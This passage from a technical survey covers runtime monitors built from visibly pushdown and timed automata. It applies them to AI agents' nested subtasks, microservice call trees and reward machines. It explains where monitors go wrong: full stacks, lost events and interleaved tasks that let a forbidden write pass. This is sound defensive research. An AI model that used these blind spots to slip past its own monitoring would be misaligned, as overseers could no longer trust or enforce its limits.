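Fewer locations would not be enough, because any two of the 45 pairs need different ones. If two pairs have different depths, some number of *close* events breaks the rule in one case but not in the other. If the depths are equal but the numbers of read-only tasks differ, some number of *close* events returns one to a writing task while the other is still in a read-only task, and a *write* then distinguishes them.

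A table of 46 rows is easy to generate and check, so at this depth an engineer could reasonably leave out the stack. The same construction shows that two counters can replace the stack for this rule at any depth, but only because writing and read-only tasks come in a fixed order. If each subtask instead works in one of five folders, may write only there, and may open a subtask for any folder, the monitor must store the full sequence of folders, and a finite automaton soon becomes too large.

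| Maximum depth | Finite automaton, delegation rule | Finite automaton, five folders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 156 |
| 8 | 45 | 488,281 |
| 20 | 231 | about 119 trillion |

These figures leave out ⊥. A visibly pushdown automaton for the five folders has five working locations regardless of depth. A stack is necessary only if the depth has no limit or the finite version is too large. A real monitor has limited memory, so its stack also has a maximum height, and the designer has to decide what happens when the stack is full. The cautious choice is to treat the next *open* as a violation.

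### Why the event has to decide

An ordinary pushdown automaton can choose its stack operation based on its location as well as the event. This lets it express more rules, but makes them much harder to combine and analyse.

Suppose a second rule requires every subtask to read something before it closes, where *read* is another internal event. Its automaton also needs two working locations, for "has read" and "has not read yet", and it too pushes the caller's location on every *open*. A single automaton can check both rules by using pairs of locations and pairs of stack symbols, with one member of each pair from each automaton. This works because both automata push and pop on the same events, so their stacks always have the same height.

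This construction works only if the visibly pushdown automata agree on which symbols push and which pop. For example, in traces where all the a's come first, then the b's, then the c's, one pushdown automaton can check that there are as many b's as a's by pushing on a and popping on b. Another can check that there are as many c's as b's by pushing on b and popping on c. Each is visibly pushdown, but on each b one pops while the other pushes, so they cannot share a stack, and no single pushdown automaton can check both conditions.

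As with deterministic timed automata, the designer can form the complement by swapping accepting and non-accepting locations. For the delegation rule, an automaton that accepts in ⊥ instead of in W and R recognises exactly the violations.

Alur and Madhusudan compare the main classes of language, where a language is the set of traces that an automaton accepts. "Yes" in the table means that applying the operation to languages in a class always produces a language in that class. The last column shows whether an algorithm can decide if one automaton accepts every trace that another accepts.

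| Automata | Union | Intersection | Complement | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | yes | yes | yes | decidable |
| Pushdown | yes | no | no | undecidable |
| Deterministic pushdown | no | no | yes | undecidable |
| Visibly pushdown | yes | yes | yes | decidable |

A monitor can check two rules by running two automata. The operations are more useful before deployment, for instance to find out whether one rule implies another. An engineer can also use them to check a program. If an automaton P describes the program's possible traces and S the permitted ones, the program is correct exactly when P and the complement of S have no trace in common. Checking whether a visibly pushdown automaton accepts any trace takes time proportional to the cube of its number of locations. A language model has no such P, but the software around it, which opens and closes the tasks, may have one.

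*Conformance Checking for Pushdown Reactive Systems based on Visibly Pushdown Languages* (Bonifacio, 2023) describes a system's desirable behaviour with one visibly pushdown language and its undesirable behaviour with another. The method tests an implementation against both, but the tester must know the implementation's internal structure, so the method again suits the surrounding software better than the learned part.

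### Making an automaton deterministic

The delegation automaton was deterministic from the start. An automaton translated from a formula is often nondeterministic, so it may have several runs on the same trace. A program can follow all the runs of a finite automaton by storing the set of locations they have reached. If the automaton has a stack, the program also has to record which stack belongs to which location.

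Suppose an automaton in location p can respond to *open* either by staying in p and pushing A or by moving to q and pushing B. A *close* in p with B on top of the stack leads to a violation, but no run reaches that combination. A program that stored the possible locations {p, q} and the possible top symbols {A, B} separately would treat p with B as possible and raise a false alarm on *close*.

Alur and Madhusudan solve this by postponing the push. Each location of their deterministic automaton consists of two sets:

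- R contains the locations that the original automaton may have reached by now;
- S contains every pair (q, q′) such that a run that was in q just after the current task opened can now be in q′.

On a call, the new automaton pushes S, R and the call event. It then updates R and restarts S with the pairs (q, q), since nothing has happened in the new task yet. On a return, it pops the stored S, R and call event. It then looks for combinations of a call transition on that event that pushes some symbol and leads to q, a pair (q, q′) in the current S, and a return transition from q′ that pops the same symbol. These combinations describe everything the completed subtask could have done, and the automaton applies them to the popped S and R. In the example, the only combinations are p with A and q with B, so there is no false alarm.

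If the original automaton has n locations, there are 2^(n²) possible sets S and 2ⁿ possible sets R, so the deterministic version has at most 2^(n² + n) locations, or 2^O(n²). This is 4,096 for n = 3 and more than a billion for n = 5. For a finite automaton with n = 3, the limit is 8. Growth of this order is unavoidable in the worst case, but a monitor does not need to build the whole table because it can compute the current S and R as events arrive.

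This result applies to finite traces, which are all that a monitor reads. Determinisation can fail over infinite traces. Alur and Madhusudan's example is the property that the stack height is at most some fixed n at infinitely many positions. A nondeterministic automaton can recognise this property by guessing the positions after which the stack never falls lower, but none of the usual deterministic versions can recognise it.

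### Nested words and CaRet

The events determine the stack's height, so they also determine which *close* matches which *open*. A nested word is a trace with these links added. *First-Order and Temporal Logics for Nested Words* (Alur, Arenas and colleagues, 2008) writes the links as a relation μ, where μ(i, j) means that the return at position j matches the call at position i. In the trace *open_r, open_r, close, write*, the only link is μ(2, 3). The call at position 1 is pending, meaning it has no return yet. Pending calls are normal in monitoring because a trace usually ends while some task is still open.

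The links make it possible to write rules in a logic instead of drawing automata. Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan, in *A Temporal Logic of Nested Calls and Returns*, extend linear temporal logic to a logic called CaRet. Ordinary temporal logic has one way to move from a position to another, which is to go to the next event. CaRet has three:

- The global successor is simply the next event.
- The abstract successor of a call is its matching return, so it skips the whole subtask. For any other event it is the next event, unless that is a return, in which case there is none.
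- The caller is the innermost call that is still open at this position.

With □ for "always" and ○⁻ for "at the caller", most of the delegation rule fits in one line:

□((*write* ∨ *open_w*) → ¬○⁻ *open_r*).

A *write* or an *open_w* must never have an *open_r* as its caller. In the failing trace, the caller of the *write* at position 4 is the *open_r* at position 1, because the other *open_r* has already closed. A *write* or *open_w* at the top level has no caller, so the condition holds. A *close* with nothing open needs a separate formula.

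A rule can cover the whole stack by stepping repeatedly from each call to its caller. For example, it can require that module A run only inside module B, with no call to C in between. Such rules are similar to the security checks that Java makes on the chain of callers.

The abstract successor, written ○ᵃ, is useful for conditions before and after a subtask. Suppose that if a project's tests pass when a subtask opens, they must also pass when it closes. With p for "the tests pass", the rule is

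□((*call* ∧ p) → ¬○ᵃ ¬p).

The double negation means that a subtask that never closes does not break the rule. The stronger formula □((*call* ∧ p) → ○ᵃ p) also requires every subtask that opens with passing tests to close, but no finite trace can show that a subtask will never close. A monitor can therefore detect only violations of the first formula. The automaton for the first formula has a single working location and pushes the test result on every *open*. Apart from a stray *close*, the only violation is a subtask that opens with passing tests and closes with failing ones.

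CaRet does not cover everything that the automata can check. Alur, Arenas and colleagues compare three rules about locks:

1. Every lock is eventually followed by an unlock.
2. If a task locks something, the same task unlocks it before closing.
3. If a task locks something, an unlock follows before that task closes, whether in the task itself or in one of its subtasks.

CaRet can express the first two rules but seems unable to express the third, although the paper does not prove this. The paper proposes another logic, NWTL, that can express all three. An automaton can easily check the third rule using two bits. Bit b is 1 if the current task has a lock with no unlock after it, and bit u is 1 if any unlock has occurred since the current task opened.

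- *lock* sets b to 1.
- *unlock* sets b to 0 and u to 1.
- *open* pushes both bits and sets them to 0.
- *close* is a violation if b is 1. Otherwise the automaton restores the caller's bits, and if u was 1 in the subtask, it sets the caller's b to 0 and its u to 1.

The last step passes an unlock in a subtask back to the caller. Four working locations are enough, one for each combination of the bits. Bozzelli and Sánchez report in *Visibly Linear Temporal Logic* that CaRet and NWTL are both strictly less expressive than the automata over infinite traces, and that their own logic, VLTL, matches the automata in expressive power.

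### Rules that do not fit

Each return pops exactly one symbol, so if the agent's software can cancel three nested subtasks with a single command, the monitor has to receive three *close* events. Cancelling every open task at once is easier to handle, because the monitor can use a trick from one of Alur and Madhusudan's proofs. The automaton moves to a marked copy of its initial location, where it treats the stack as empty whatever is on it. The next *open* pushes a marked symbol, and the *close* that pops this symbol brings the automaton back to the marked location.

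The stack alphabet is finite, so the automaton cannot push arbitrary values such as file names or timestamps. A limit on how long a subtask may stay open therefore requires extending the model.

Visibly pushdown automata also cannot check some counting rules. Suppose an agent moves files into and out of a folder and may finish only when it has moved as many in as out. If *in* is a call and *out* is a return, the stack can record how many more files went in than out. But if the agent starts by moving files out, the automaton reads only the bottom marker at each *out*, so the stack cannot record how many more went out than in. Making *out* the call and *in* the return causes the same problem when the agent starts by moving files in. An ordinary pushdown automaton can check the rule by pushing for whichever kind of event is ahead. Alur and Madhusudan show that every such automaton becomes visibly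 pushdown if each event carries a tag for the stack operation it requires, but here the software that adds the tags would already have to keep the count.

Interleaved tasks are a more serious limit for agents, because parallel subtasks may not close in last-in, first-out order. Suppose the top level starts a writing task A and, while A is running, a read-only task B. A ends first, and then B writes a file. The monitor reads *open_w, open_r, close, write*, treats the *close* as the end of B, returns to W and allows the forbidden *write*. If A is read-only and B is the writing task, the monitor reads *open_r, open_w* and reports that a read-only task has opened a writing one, although the top level opened both.

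Adding names to the events does not let a visibly pushdown automaton solve this. Suppose there are two kinds of task, and neither kind may ever have more ends than starts. No pushdown automaton of any type can check this rule. If several tasks of the first kind start, followed by several of the second, the symbols for the first kind lie lower in the stack. When tasks of the first kind end first, the automaton can reach their symbols only by removing the ones above, which it still needs for the second kind.

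A program with two counters can check it easily, and a monitor may also use several stacks. But the engineer can then no longer analyse such monitors with general algorithms. Winkler and colleagues note that their verification problem would become undecidable if the system and the rule had independent stacks.

If tasks nest properly within each parallel strand, and every event is labeled with its strand, the simplest solution is to run a separate copy of the automaton for each strand. Rules that span several strands need another monitor that reads all the events. To check that only one writing task runs at a time, that monitor can be a finite automaton, provided each *close* is also labeled with the kind of task that ended.

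## Checking a nested property during operation

The loop that runs a visibly pushdown automaton beside a controller needs a stack but no clocks:

```
location ← initial location
stack ← empty
repeat:
    wait for the next event e
    if e is a call:
        (location, symbol) ← δ_call(location, e)
        push symbol
    if e is a return:
        symbol ← # if the stack is empty, otherwise pop
        location ← δ_ret(location, e, symbol)
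    if e is internal:
        location ← δ_int(location, e)
    if location is ⊥: report "violated" and stop
    otherwise: report "undecided"
```

Each pass takes one table lookup and at most one push or pop, regardless of trace length or stack height. The stack holds one symbol per open call, so memory use depends on how deeply tasks nest, not the total number of tasks. If an agent opens and closes a million subtasks one after another, the stack never needs to hold more than one symbol. The delegation rule forbids a read-only subtask from writing or opening a subtask that is allowed to write. Each symbol for this rule is a single bit, so one kilobyte covers 8,192 open tasks.

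### When the stack is full

An agent that keeps delegating to itself can fill a stack of any fixed size. If the monitor can block events, the simplest response is to refuse the next *open* once the stack is full. The refused task never starts, so the stack still matches the open tasks and every verdict stays exact.

A monitor that can only observe has to let a call happen even when its stack is full, and then stop reporting exact verdicts for a while. Suppose the stack holds two symbols and the monitor receives *open_w, open_r, open_r, close*. The third *open* should push R, but the stack is full, so the monitor adds one to a counter of unstored calls. It still has the right location, because entering a task does not require a pop. At the *close* the counter returns to zero, but the monitor has no record of the caller's permission, so the location could be W or R.

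What happens next depends on the following event. Another *close* pops the W stored earlier and leads to W from either location, which makes the monitor exact again. A *write* is allowed in W and forbidden in R, so the monitor should report that the rule may have been broken. (In this trace it has been, since the caller was read-only.)

The monitor could also make room by discarding the oldest symbol on its stack. Its verdicts then remain exact for the deepest tasks but become unclear when the agent returns to the outermost ones. This is a poor choice if the outermost tasks have the most dangerous permissions.

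### When a return goes missing

The loop cannot detect that a lost *close* has left the stack one symbol too high. To make this detectable, the software that opens the tasks can attach the current depth to every event. If a *write* arrives with depth 0 while the stack holds one symbol, a *close* is missing. The monitor pops the extra symbol, returns to W and correctly allows the *write*.

A lost *open* is harder to repair. The depth shows that a symbol is missing but not which one, so the monitor again has to continue with several possible locations. Depth numbers also don't reveal a lost *close* followed by a lost *open*, because the two errors cancel out.

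The monitor can detect that case if every event carries its task's number and the monitor stores these numbers beside the stack symbols. An event from an unknown task then reveals the loss. If tasks always nest, a *close* for a task further down the stack shows that all the tasks above it have ended too. Neither method can recover a violation that was among the lost events.

### Final verdicts as early as possible

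The loop never retracts "violated", because ⊥ is absorbing, but it may report a violation later than necessary. Suppose that every subtask must eventually end and must itself write a summary first. Under the delegation rule, a read-only subtask is then a violation as soon as it opens, because it must not write, so it cannot end correctly, and it must not stay open forever. An automaton that checks only for forbidden events would not report the violation until the subtask's *write* or *close*, perhaps an hour later.

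In *Impartiality and Anticipation for Monitoring of Visibly Context-free Properties*, Decker, Leucker and Thoma separate two requirements for a monitor's verdicts, that they be final and that they come early. A monitor is impartial if it reports "violated" or "satisfied" only when every continuation of the trace would get the same verdict, so it never retracts one. It is anticipatory if it also reports the verdict after the shortest trace that determines it.

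The first construction gives impartial monitors for the part of CaRet that refers only to the future. It splits "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", which is useful when a run stops early. If a run ends with a subtask still open, the rule that every subtask must end is presumably false. A ban on deleting files is presumably true if no file has been deleted. At each call, the monitor pushes whatever must hold at the matching return onto its stack, then pops and checks it at that return. But it does not check whether all outstanding obligations can be met together, so in the summary example it would report only "presumably false" when the read-only subtask opens.

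After each event, an anticipatory monitor has to solve an emptiness problem by checking whether the property's automaton accepts any infinite continuation from the current location and stack. For a finite automaton, an engineer can compute the answer for every location in advance, but a stack allows infinitely many combinations of location and stack contents.

Decker and colleagues use a result by Bouajjani, Esparza and Maler, who showed that a finite automaton can recognise the combinations of location and stack from which an accepting continuation exists. This automaton starts in a state that corresponds to the current location, reads the stack as a word, and accepts if such a continuation exists. An algorithm can construct it in polynomial time.

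Reading the whole stack after every event would slow the monitor as tasks nest more deeply. The monitor instead stores the second automaton's progress next to each stack symbol, with one state for every possible starting location. A push advances these states by one step, and a pop uncovers the ones stored below, so the answer is always at the top of the stack.

The property's own automaton reads infinite traces, but the combined automaton reads only finite ones, so the usual determinisation works. A second combined automaton, built for the negated property, gives the verdict "satisfied for good".

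Most of the computation happens before operation, when the monitor is constructed from a CaRet formula. This can take doubly exponential time for the impartial version and triply exponential time for the anticipatory one. The paper proves its constructions correct but contains no experiments, so it does not show how large the monitors become for typical rules.

### A monitor for microservices

In *SafeTree*, Grewal, Godfrey and Hsu (2025) built and measured a visibly pushdown monitor for microservices, small programs that together form a web application and call one another over a network. One user request can set off a tree of calls. In their hospital example, the service Test must call De-identify, which removes personal details, before it calls Lab, which sends patient records to an outside laboratory. Existing tools control which service may call which, but they cannot express rules about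 a sequence of calls.

Every request to a service is a call event and every response is a return. Since a service waits for each response before it continues, the events nest properly. A policy begins with *start S*, which applies it to each subtree whose root belongs to the set S and has no ancestor in S. The rest of the policy takes one of four forms:

- *Call-sequence* compares the calls in the subtree, in the order in which they begin, with a regular expression and ignores nesting.
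- *∀-path* requires a chain of calls from the root that matches one expression. Below the end of that chain, every path down to a leaf must match another.
- *∀-child* also starts from a matching chain, but requires every subtree directly below its end to satisfy a further policy.
- *∃-child* requires some of those subtrees to satisfy a list of policies in the given order.

The first form is enough to keep requests from European users away from the main database, by requiring every call after the first to go to a service other than that database. The rule about patient records uses the last form and requires a call to De-identify, followed at some point by a call to Lab.

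This version of the rule allows other calls before, between and after the calls to De-identify and Lab, so the sequence Lab, De-identify, Lab satisfies it even though the first call sends the original records. Grewal and colleagues also give a stricter *call-sequence* policy for teams that want exactly one call to Lab, after De-identify.

A compiler turns each policy into a deterministic visibly pushdown automaton, which runs without a central monitor. The applications use Istio, a service mesh that places a small proxy beside each service to handle its network traffic. A header in the HTTP messages carries the automaton's current location. When a request arrives, the proxy looks up the transition, updates the header and keeps the pushed symbol in its own memory. When the response leaves, the proxy retrieves the symbol it stored for that request and performs the matching pop. The stack is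 thus spread over the proxies, and Grewal and colleagues prove that this gives the same results as a single central automaton.

The monitor doesn't need access to a service's code, but the service must copy the header from each incoming request to the outgoing requests it causes, because a proxy can't match them otherwise. Many applications already do this to trace faults.

The experiments used the hospital application, which the researchers wrote themselves, and a hotel reservation system from an existing benchmark. Both are written in Go, and neither includes a machine-learned service. The table shows eight of the nine policies tested on the hospital application and the average time each added to a request.

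| Requirement | Locations | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from beta testers avoid the old version of a service | 6 | 0.70 ms |
| The new version of Test does not call old versions of De-identify or Lab | 11 | 0.42 ms |
| Requests from European users never reach the main database | 12 | 0.45 ms |
| The data vault calls no other service | 20 | 0.37 ms |
| A new appointment leads to a database call | 25 | 0.43 ms |
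| Every call made by Test leads to a payment | 25 | 0.46 ms |
| Test reaches Lab through an authentication service | 36 | 1.12 ms |
| Test calls De-identify and later Lab | 38 | 0.96 ms |

The ninth policy added 0.46 milliseconds, and three policies on the hotel system added between 0.22 and 0.44. The number of locations explains little of the variation, as one would expect if each event needs only a lookup. The smallest automaton was slower than several with four times as many locations. Network delays also vary, so small differences between policies may not be meaningful.

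The size of the call tree has more effect on the added time. In artificial applications with 3 to 1,365 calls per request, the added time grew in proportion to the number of calls, at about 0.08 milliseconds per call. Running four copies of one hotel policy at once took 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.28 milliseconds for a single copy.

The prototype logs a violation only after the whole tree of calls has finished, so if Test sends original records to the laboratory, the log entry comes too late to prevent it. Grewal and colleagues explain how the proxies could block some requests earlier, but did not build this. Their monitor also requires each service to wait for its responses, so it does not cover calls that run in parallel. In *Safe&lt;T&gt;*, Grewal lists a monitor for such calls as work in preparation.

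### A stack that gives rewards

Stack automata have also been used during training, to decide what reward a learning agent receives. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) describe this use in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to choose those that bring more reward. A reward machine is an automaton that reads what the agent does and issues a reward with each transition, so the reward can depend on earlier events. The pushdown version adds a stack.

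In one task, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and then return by exactly the same route. The machine pushes each move onto its stack on the way in. On the way back, it compares each move with the top symbol and pops the symbol if the move reverses it. The agent can also use the stack, and the researchers compared agents given the whole stack with agents given only the top symbol.

The agents given only the top symbol of the stack learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares, whereas agents given the whole stack succeeded only in the smallest. The top symbol is enough to determine the next step home. An agent given the whole stack has to learn that step separately for each route, and there can be up to 4ⁿ routes after n moves.

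These machines are not visibly pushdown, because a step to the left causes a push on the way in and a pop on the way out. Labelling each move as inward or outward would fix this, and would need only one bit to record whether the agent has found the treasure. An engineer could then turn the machine into a monitor by sending every wrong step to ⊥. Varricchione and colleagues did not do this. They used their machine to shape what the agent learns, and it gives no safety verdict. SafeTree does give verdicts, but on untrained programs, so neither study tests a visibly pushdown monitor on a learned controller.

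### Deadlines on nested tasks

If every task must end within 10 seconds and the monitor only has to report whether any task has run late, one clock is enough, however deeply the tasks nest. The monitor resets the clock when a task opens on an empty stack and raises the alarm if the clock passes 10 seconds before that task closes. Every inner task opens after this outermost task and closes before it, so an inner task can be late only if the outermost task is already late.

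If different kinds of task have different deadlines, the monitor needs one clock per kind. It starts each clock when a task of that kind opens and no other task of that kind is open. The stack symbol records which *open* started the clock, so the monitor can stop the clock at the matching *close*.

The problem is harder if the monitor must report at each *close* whether the task being closed was late. In the trace (*open*, 0)(*open*, 5)(*close*, 12)(*close*, 13), the inner task took 7 seconds and the outer one 13.

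| Event | Time since the outermost *open* | Time since the latest *open* | Time since the matching *open* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*close*, 12) | 12 | 7 | 7, on time |
| (*close*, 13) | 13 | 8 | 13, late |

The monitor judges both the inner and the outer task correctly if it pushes a time stamp with each symbol and subtracts it from the current time when the task closes. A clock for the outermost task would make the inner task wrongly appear late, and a clock that restarts at every *open* would make the outer task wrongly appear on time.

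A larger fixed number of clocks would not solve this, because more tasks can open in quick succession than the automaton has clocks. For the same reason, no deterministic timed automaton can detect two commands exactly one second apart.

Time stamps also make it easy to raise the alarm before a late task closes. If all tasks have the same time limit, they reach it in the order they opened, so the monitor needs only one timer, set for the oldest open task that is not yet late.

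### Automata with both clocks and a stack

A running monitor can store time stamps without any further theory. But an engineer who wants to compare two rules in advance, or check a model of the surrounding software against a rule, needs a class of automata for which algorithms can answer such questions. Adding ordinary clocks to visibly pushdown automata makes one of the most useful checks impossible in general. *Event-Clock Nested Automata* (Bozzelli, Murano and Peron, 2017) reports that no algorithm can decide whether one such automaton accepts every trace that another accepts, even if the first has only one clock.

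According to *Verification for Timed Automata extended with Unbounded Discrete Data Structures* (2014), it is decidable whether a timed automaton with one clock accepts every trace, and whether a visibly pushdown automaton does. Combining one clock with a stack makes the question undecidable, even if the stack serves only as a counter.

These results concern nondeterministic automata. The monitor with one clock for the outermost task is deterministic, so it is easy to complement. The comparison then reduces to checking whether a single automaton accepts any trace, which is still decidable with clocks and a stack.

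Event-clock visibly pushdown automata avoid the problem for nondeterministic rules as well, because the trace alone determines their clock values. An algorithm can compare two of these automata, although it may need exponential time. But the clocks don't account for nesting. The recording clock for *open* restarts at every *open*, so it reads 8 when the outer task in the example closes after 13 seconds.

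Bozzelli and colleagues therefore add clocks that follow the nesting. One kind of clock uses only events within the current task and skips completed subtasks. At a *close*, the nearest earlier event on this path is the matching *open*, so the clock reads 13 for the outer task and 7 for the inner one. The deadline can then be written as a guard requiring this clock to be at most 10. Another kind of clock follows the chain of callers and can be used to check, for instance, that module A runs only inside module B and within a given time of B's start. Automata with these clocks can express more than those with ordinary event clocks, and comparing them is no harder in the worst case.

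Dense-timed pushdown automata give each stack symbol an age, which is zero or another permitted value when the automaton pushes the symbol. The ages grow at the same rate as the clocks (*Adding Time to Pushdown Automata*, 2012). A *close* can then require the age of the symbol it pops to be at most 10.

| Automata | Does it accept any trace? | Does it accept every trace that another accepts? |
|---|---|---|
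| Visibly pushdown with ordinary clocks | decidable | undecidable |
| Visibly pushdown with event clocks | decidable | decidable |
| Event clocks that follow the nesting | decidable | decidable |
| Dense-timed pushdown | decidable | undecidable |

*Zenoness for Timed Pushdown Automata* (2014) reports that deciding whether a dense-timed automaton can reach a given location takes exponential time. An engineer could use such a reachability test to check whether a model of the agent's software can ever reach a forbidden location.

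The ages on the stack do not let these automata recognise anything new. *Timed pushdown automata revisited* (2015) proves that an automaton with ordinary clocks and a stack without ages can always replace one with ages. The replacement may be nondeterministic, so this result does not necessarily contradict the argument for time stamps.

Suppose each *close* in a trace is labeled "late" or "on time", and the automaton has to check the labels. It can guess each label at the matching *open* and push the guess onto the stack. Among the tasks guessed to be on time, it needs a clock only for the outermost, since the tasks inside it are shorter. Among those guessed to be late, it needs a clock only for the innermost, since the tasks around it are longer. Two clocks are therefore enough for any nesting depth. A live monitor cannot guess how long a task will take, so it still needs the stamps.

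Ages do add expressive power if the automaton can test their fractional parts, as Clemente and Lasota (2020) explain in *Reachability relations of timed pushdown automata*. They also show that reachability remains decidable with such tests. The automaton could then require each task to last any whole number of seconds, though few safety rules are likely to need this.

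## Where the automata come from and how to check them

Every monitor described so far ran an automaton that somebody had already written. Automata can come from four sources, and each source tends to produce its own kind of mistake.

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing by hand | the designer's understanding of the rule | the automaton itself | a wrong reset or a forgotten event |
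| Requirement template | an English requirement | a ready-made automaton with the right numbers | a condition that gets lost on the way into the template |
| Temporal logic | a formula | an automaton, often nondeterministic or very large | a formula with a different meaning from the one intended |
| Inference from data | labelled runs, or a system that answers questions | a formula or an automaton | a rule that fits the examples but not the requirement |

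The braking automaton came from the first source and is small enough to check by eye. But the version with an extra reset on *ped* looks just as plausible, and no tool could have flagged the error because the designer never wrote down the intended rule.

### Filling in a template

Engineers often write the same kinds of requirement with different numbers. *A Toolchain for Verifying Safety Properties of Hybrid Automata via Pattern Templates* (Frehse, Kekatos and colleagues) provides automata for seven common patterns. Each automaton has placeholders for one or two conditions (p and s), usually a time limit T, and a trigger q that switches the rule on. The clock is t.

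| Template | Rule, once q has held | What leads to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | p never holds | p |
| Timed absence | p never holds from T after q onwards | p, once T has passed |
| Minimum duration | when p becomes true, it holds for at least T | p ends while t ≤ T |
| Maximum duration | p holds for less than T at a time | p still holds at t ≥ T |
| Bounded recurrence | p holds at least once every T | p is false and t > T |
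| Bounded response | s follows p within T | t > T without s |
| Bounded invariance | after p, s holds for at least T | s is false while t < T |

One of their examples is an electromechanical brake. Its caliper, the part that presses the pads against the disc, must reach a position of 0.05 decimetres (5 mm) within 20 milliseconds of a braking request, "with a precision of 4%". The translation takes four steps:

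1. Choose the template. One thing must follow another within a time limit, so this is a bounded response.
2. Fill in the placeholders. The rule applies from the start, so q is "true". Condition p is the braking request, T is 20 milliseconds, and s is "the position is at least 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 mm".
3. Copy the automaton. It waits for q, then for p. When p holds, it resets t and enters a pending location, which it leaves for the violation location if t exceeds 20 milliseconds. If s becomes true first, it moves to a further location that tests whether s lasts longer than an instant.
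4. Connect the automaton to the position signal.

Apart from the extra location, this is the braking automaton with different names. Frehse and colleagues ran it with a model of the brake and its programmed controller, using a tool that computes every state the model can reach. The violation location was unreachable, and adding the monitor increased the computation time from 29.4 to 31.7 seconds.

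The filled-in template no longer matches the English exactly. A precision of 4% suggests an upper limit of 5.2 mm as well, but s has only the lower limit. The mismatch is more serious for a second requirement, that the caliper's speed "at contact" be below 2 mm/s. Frehse and colleagues use the absence template with p as "the speed is at least 2 mm/s", which, read literally, forbids such speeds at all times. No brake could satisfy both rules as written, because a caliper that starts at zero and travels 4.8 mm in 20 milliseconds averages 240 mm/s. Changing p to "the caliper is touching the disc and its speed is at least 2 mm/s" restores the contact condition.

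If the trigger q never holds, every run satisfies the rule, so a misspelled signal name in q can produce a monitor that never raises an alarm.

### Translating temporal logic

A formula can express combinations for which no template exists. The full braking rule, including its ban on accelerating, is

□(*ped* → (¬*acc* U≤0.3 *brake*)),

where U means "until" and the limit says how soon the *brake* must come. Small changes to this formula alter the rule a lot. With "and" in place of the arrow, it would require a pedestrian at every moment. Without □, it would cover only a pedestrian at the very start of the trace. De Matos Pedro, Pereira and colleagues, in *A Compositional Monitoring Framework for Hard Real-Time Systems*, give a formula without □ for a task that must respond to a fault within a time limit. It covers later faults only if the monitor evaluates it afresh at every moment.

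The resulting timed automaton's determinism depends mainly on whether the monitor has to guess future events. The trace so far settles a formula about the past, such as "a *ped* occurred within the last second", which needs only one clock that restarts on every *ped*. Many formulas about the future can be rewritten as formulas about the past. For example, the core of the braking rule becomes "there is no *ped* more than 0.3 seconds ago without a *brake* since". Formulas that only measure the time since the last event of some kind lead to event-clock automata, which an algorithm can always make deterministic.

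Rules that refer to exact instants cause problems whether those instants are in the past or the future. Metric temporal logic allows such rules, and de Matos Pedro and colleagues report that Nickovic and colleagues translate the whole logic into nondeterministic timed automata and then determinise them. This cannot work for the rule about two commands exactly one second apart, which the logic can express, unless the number of events per second is bounded.

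A general translation can also use far more clocks than the rule requires. Frehse and colleagues give the formula □◇[99,100](x < 2), which requires that at every moment, x will be below 2 at some point between 99 and 100 time units later. They say the translation needs 200 clocks. But the formula is equivalent to "from time 99 onwards, x is below 2 at least once in every time unit", which is a bounded recurrence. A monitor designed from this version needs one clock, first to wait until time 99 and then to measure how long x has stayed at 2 or above. This simplification doesn't work if each deadline starts with an event, as in "whenever p occurs, s follows 99 to 100 time units later". Many deadlines may then be pending at once, and the monitor has to remember when each p occurred.

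The number of locations can also grow doubly exponentially, even for rules without clocks. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) compares deterministic automata with progression, which builds no automaton in advance and instead rewrites the formula after each event into what remains to be satisfied. For the rule "no *deploy* before *approve*", a *test* event leaves the formula unchanged, *approve* turns it into "true", and *deploy* turns it into "false".

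One of their test sets consists of constraints that a program mined from records of business processes. They joined the constraints for each process into one large formula and allowed 180 seconds for each pair of formula and trace.

| Method | Pairs completed, of 3,637 | Median time when completed |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton, built with the tool Spot | 2,621 | 0.01 s |
| Progression | 3,535 | 0.19 s |
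| Both in parallel, switching to the automaton once it exists | 3,577 | 0.11 s |

The automaton is faster once built, and nearly all its timeouts happened during construction. Using several small automata, as Schneider recommends, would avoid much of the construction work, but they would not detect when two rules can no longer both hold.

### Mining rules from driving data

A safety rule for a car may refer to something that the car cannot measure, such as the true distance to another vehicle. A simulator does have this information. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, use it to find a substitute rule over signals that the car can observe:

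1. They simulate 2,000 runs and record both the true state and the car's own signals.
2. The given rule labels each run safe or unsafe.
3. They cut the last 100 steps from every recording, so that the new rule has to predict a violation.
4. A search looks for a short formula that separates safe recordings from unsafe ones. It replaces parts of a random formula and keeps improvements, but early on it also accepts some changes for the worse.
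5. The search runs ten times, on 200 recordings each. The ten formulas vote, and a vote counts for more if the recording is far from that formula's threshold.

In the first case study, a car uses a camera to follow another and must keep a distance of 5 to 15 on the simulator's scale. A dark box beside the road can mislead it. In the second, a neural network must detect traffic cones around a broken-down car early enough for a lane change. The table gives averages over ten repetitions on 400 new runs. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of unsafe runs that caused an alarm.

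| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following, mined rules | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Following, rule "true" | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Cones, mined rules | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Cones, rule "true" | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

The rule "true" never raises an alarm. An older mining method produced it in both cases, because unsafe runs are rare and a rule that ignores them is usually right. For the cones, "true" even has the higher accuracy. Nesterini and colleagues avoid this outcome by heavily penalising any formula that misclassifies more than 70% of either the safe or the unsafe runs.

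Their mined formulas are short enough to read. One requires the number of black pixels in the camera image to fall below 38 at some point after step 321 and stay there. On a finite recording, "from some point on, p always holds" is true exactly when p holds at the last observation. The formula therefore tests only the last image before the cut. Their example for the cones, which sets a minimum size for the second-largest detected object, also tests only that image.

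This matters for a live monitor because the end of the run is not known in advance. The monitor would have to test every image, and an alarm raised at one image could disappear at the next. The experiments produced one verdict per run, at a moment chosen with hindsight, so they do not measure how often such a monitor would raise false alarms over a whole drive. To turn the formula into a safety automaton, a designer would also have to decide whether a single image with too many black pixels is enough to count as a violation.

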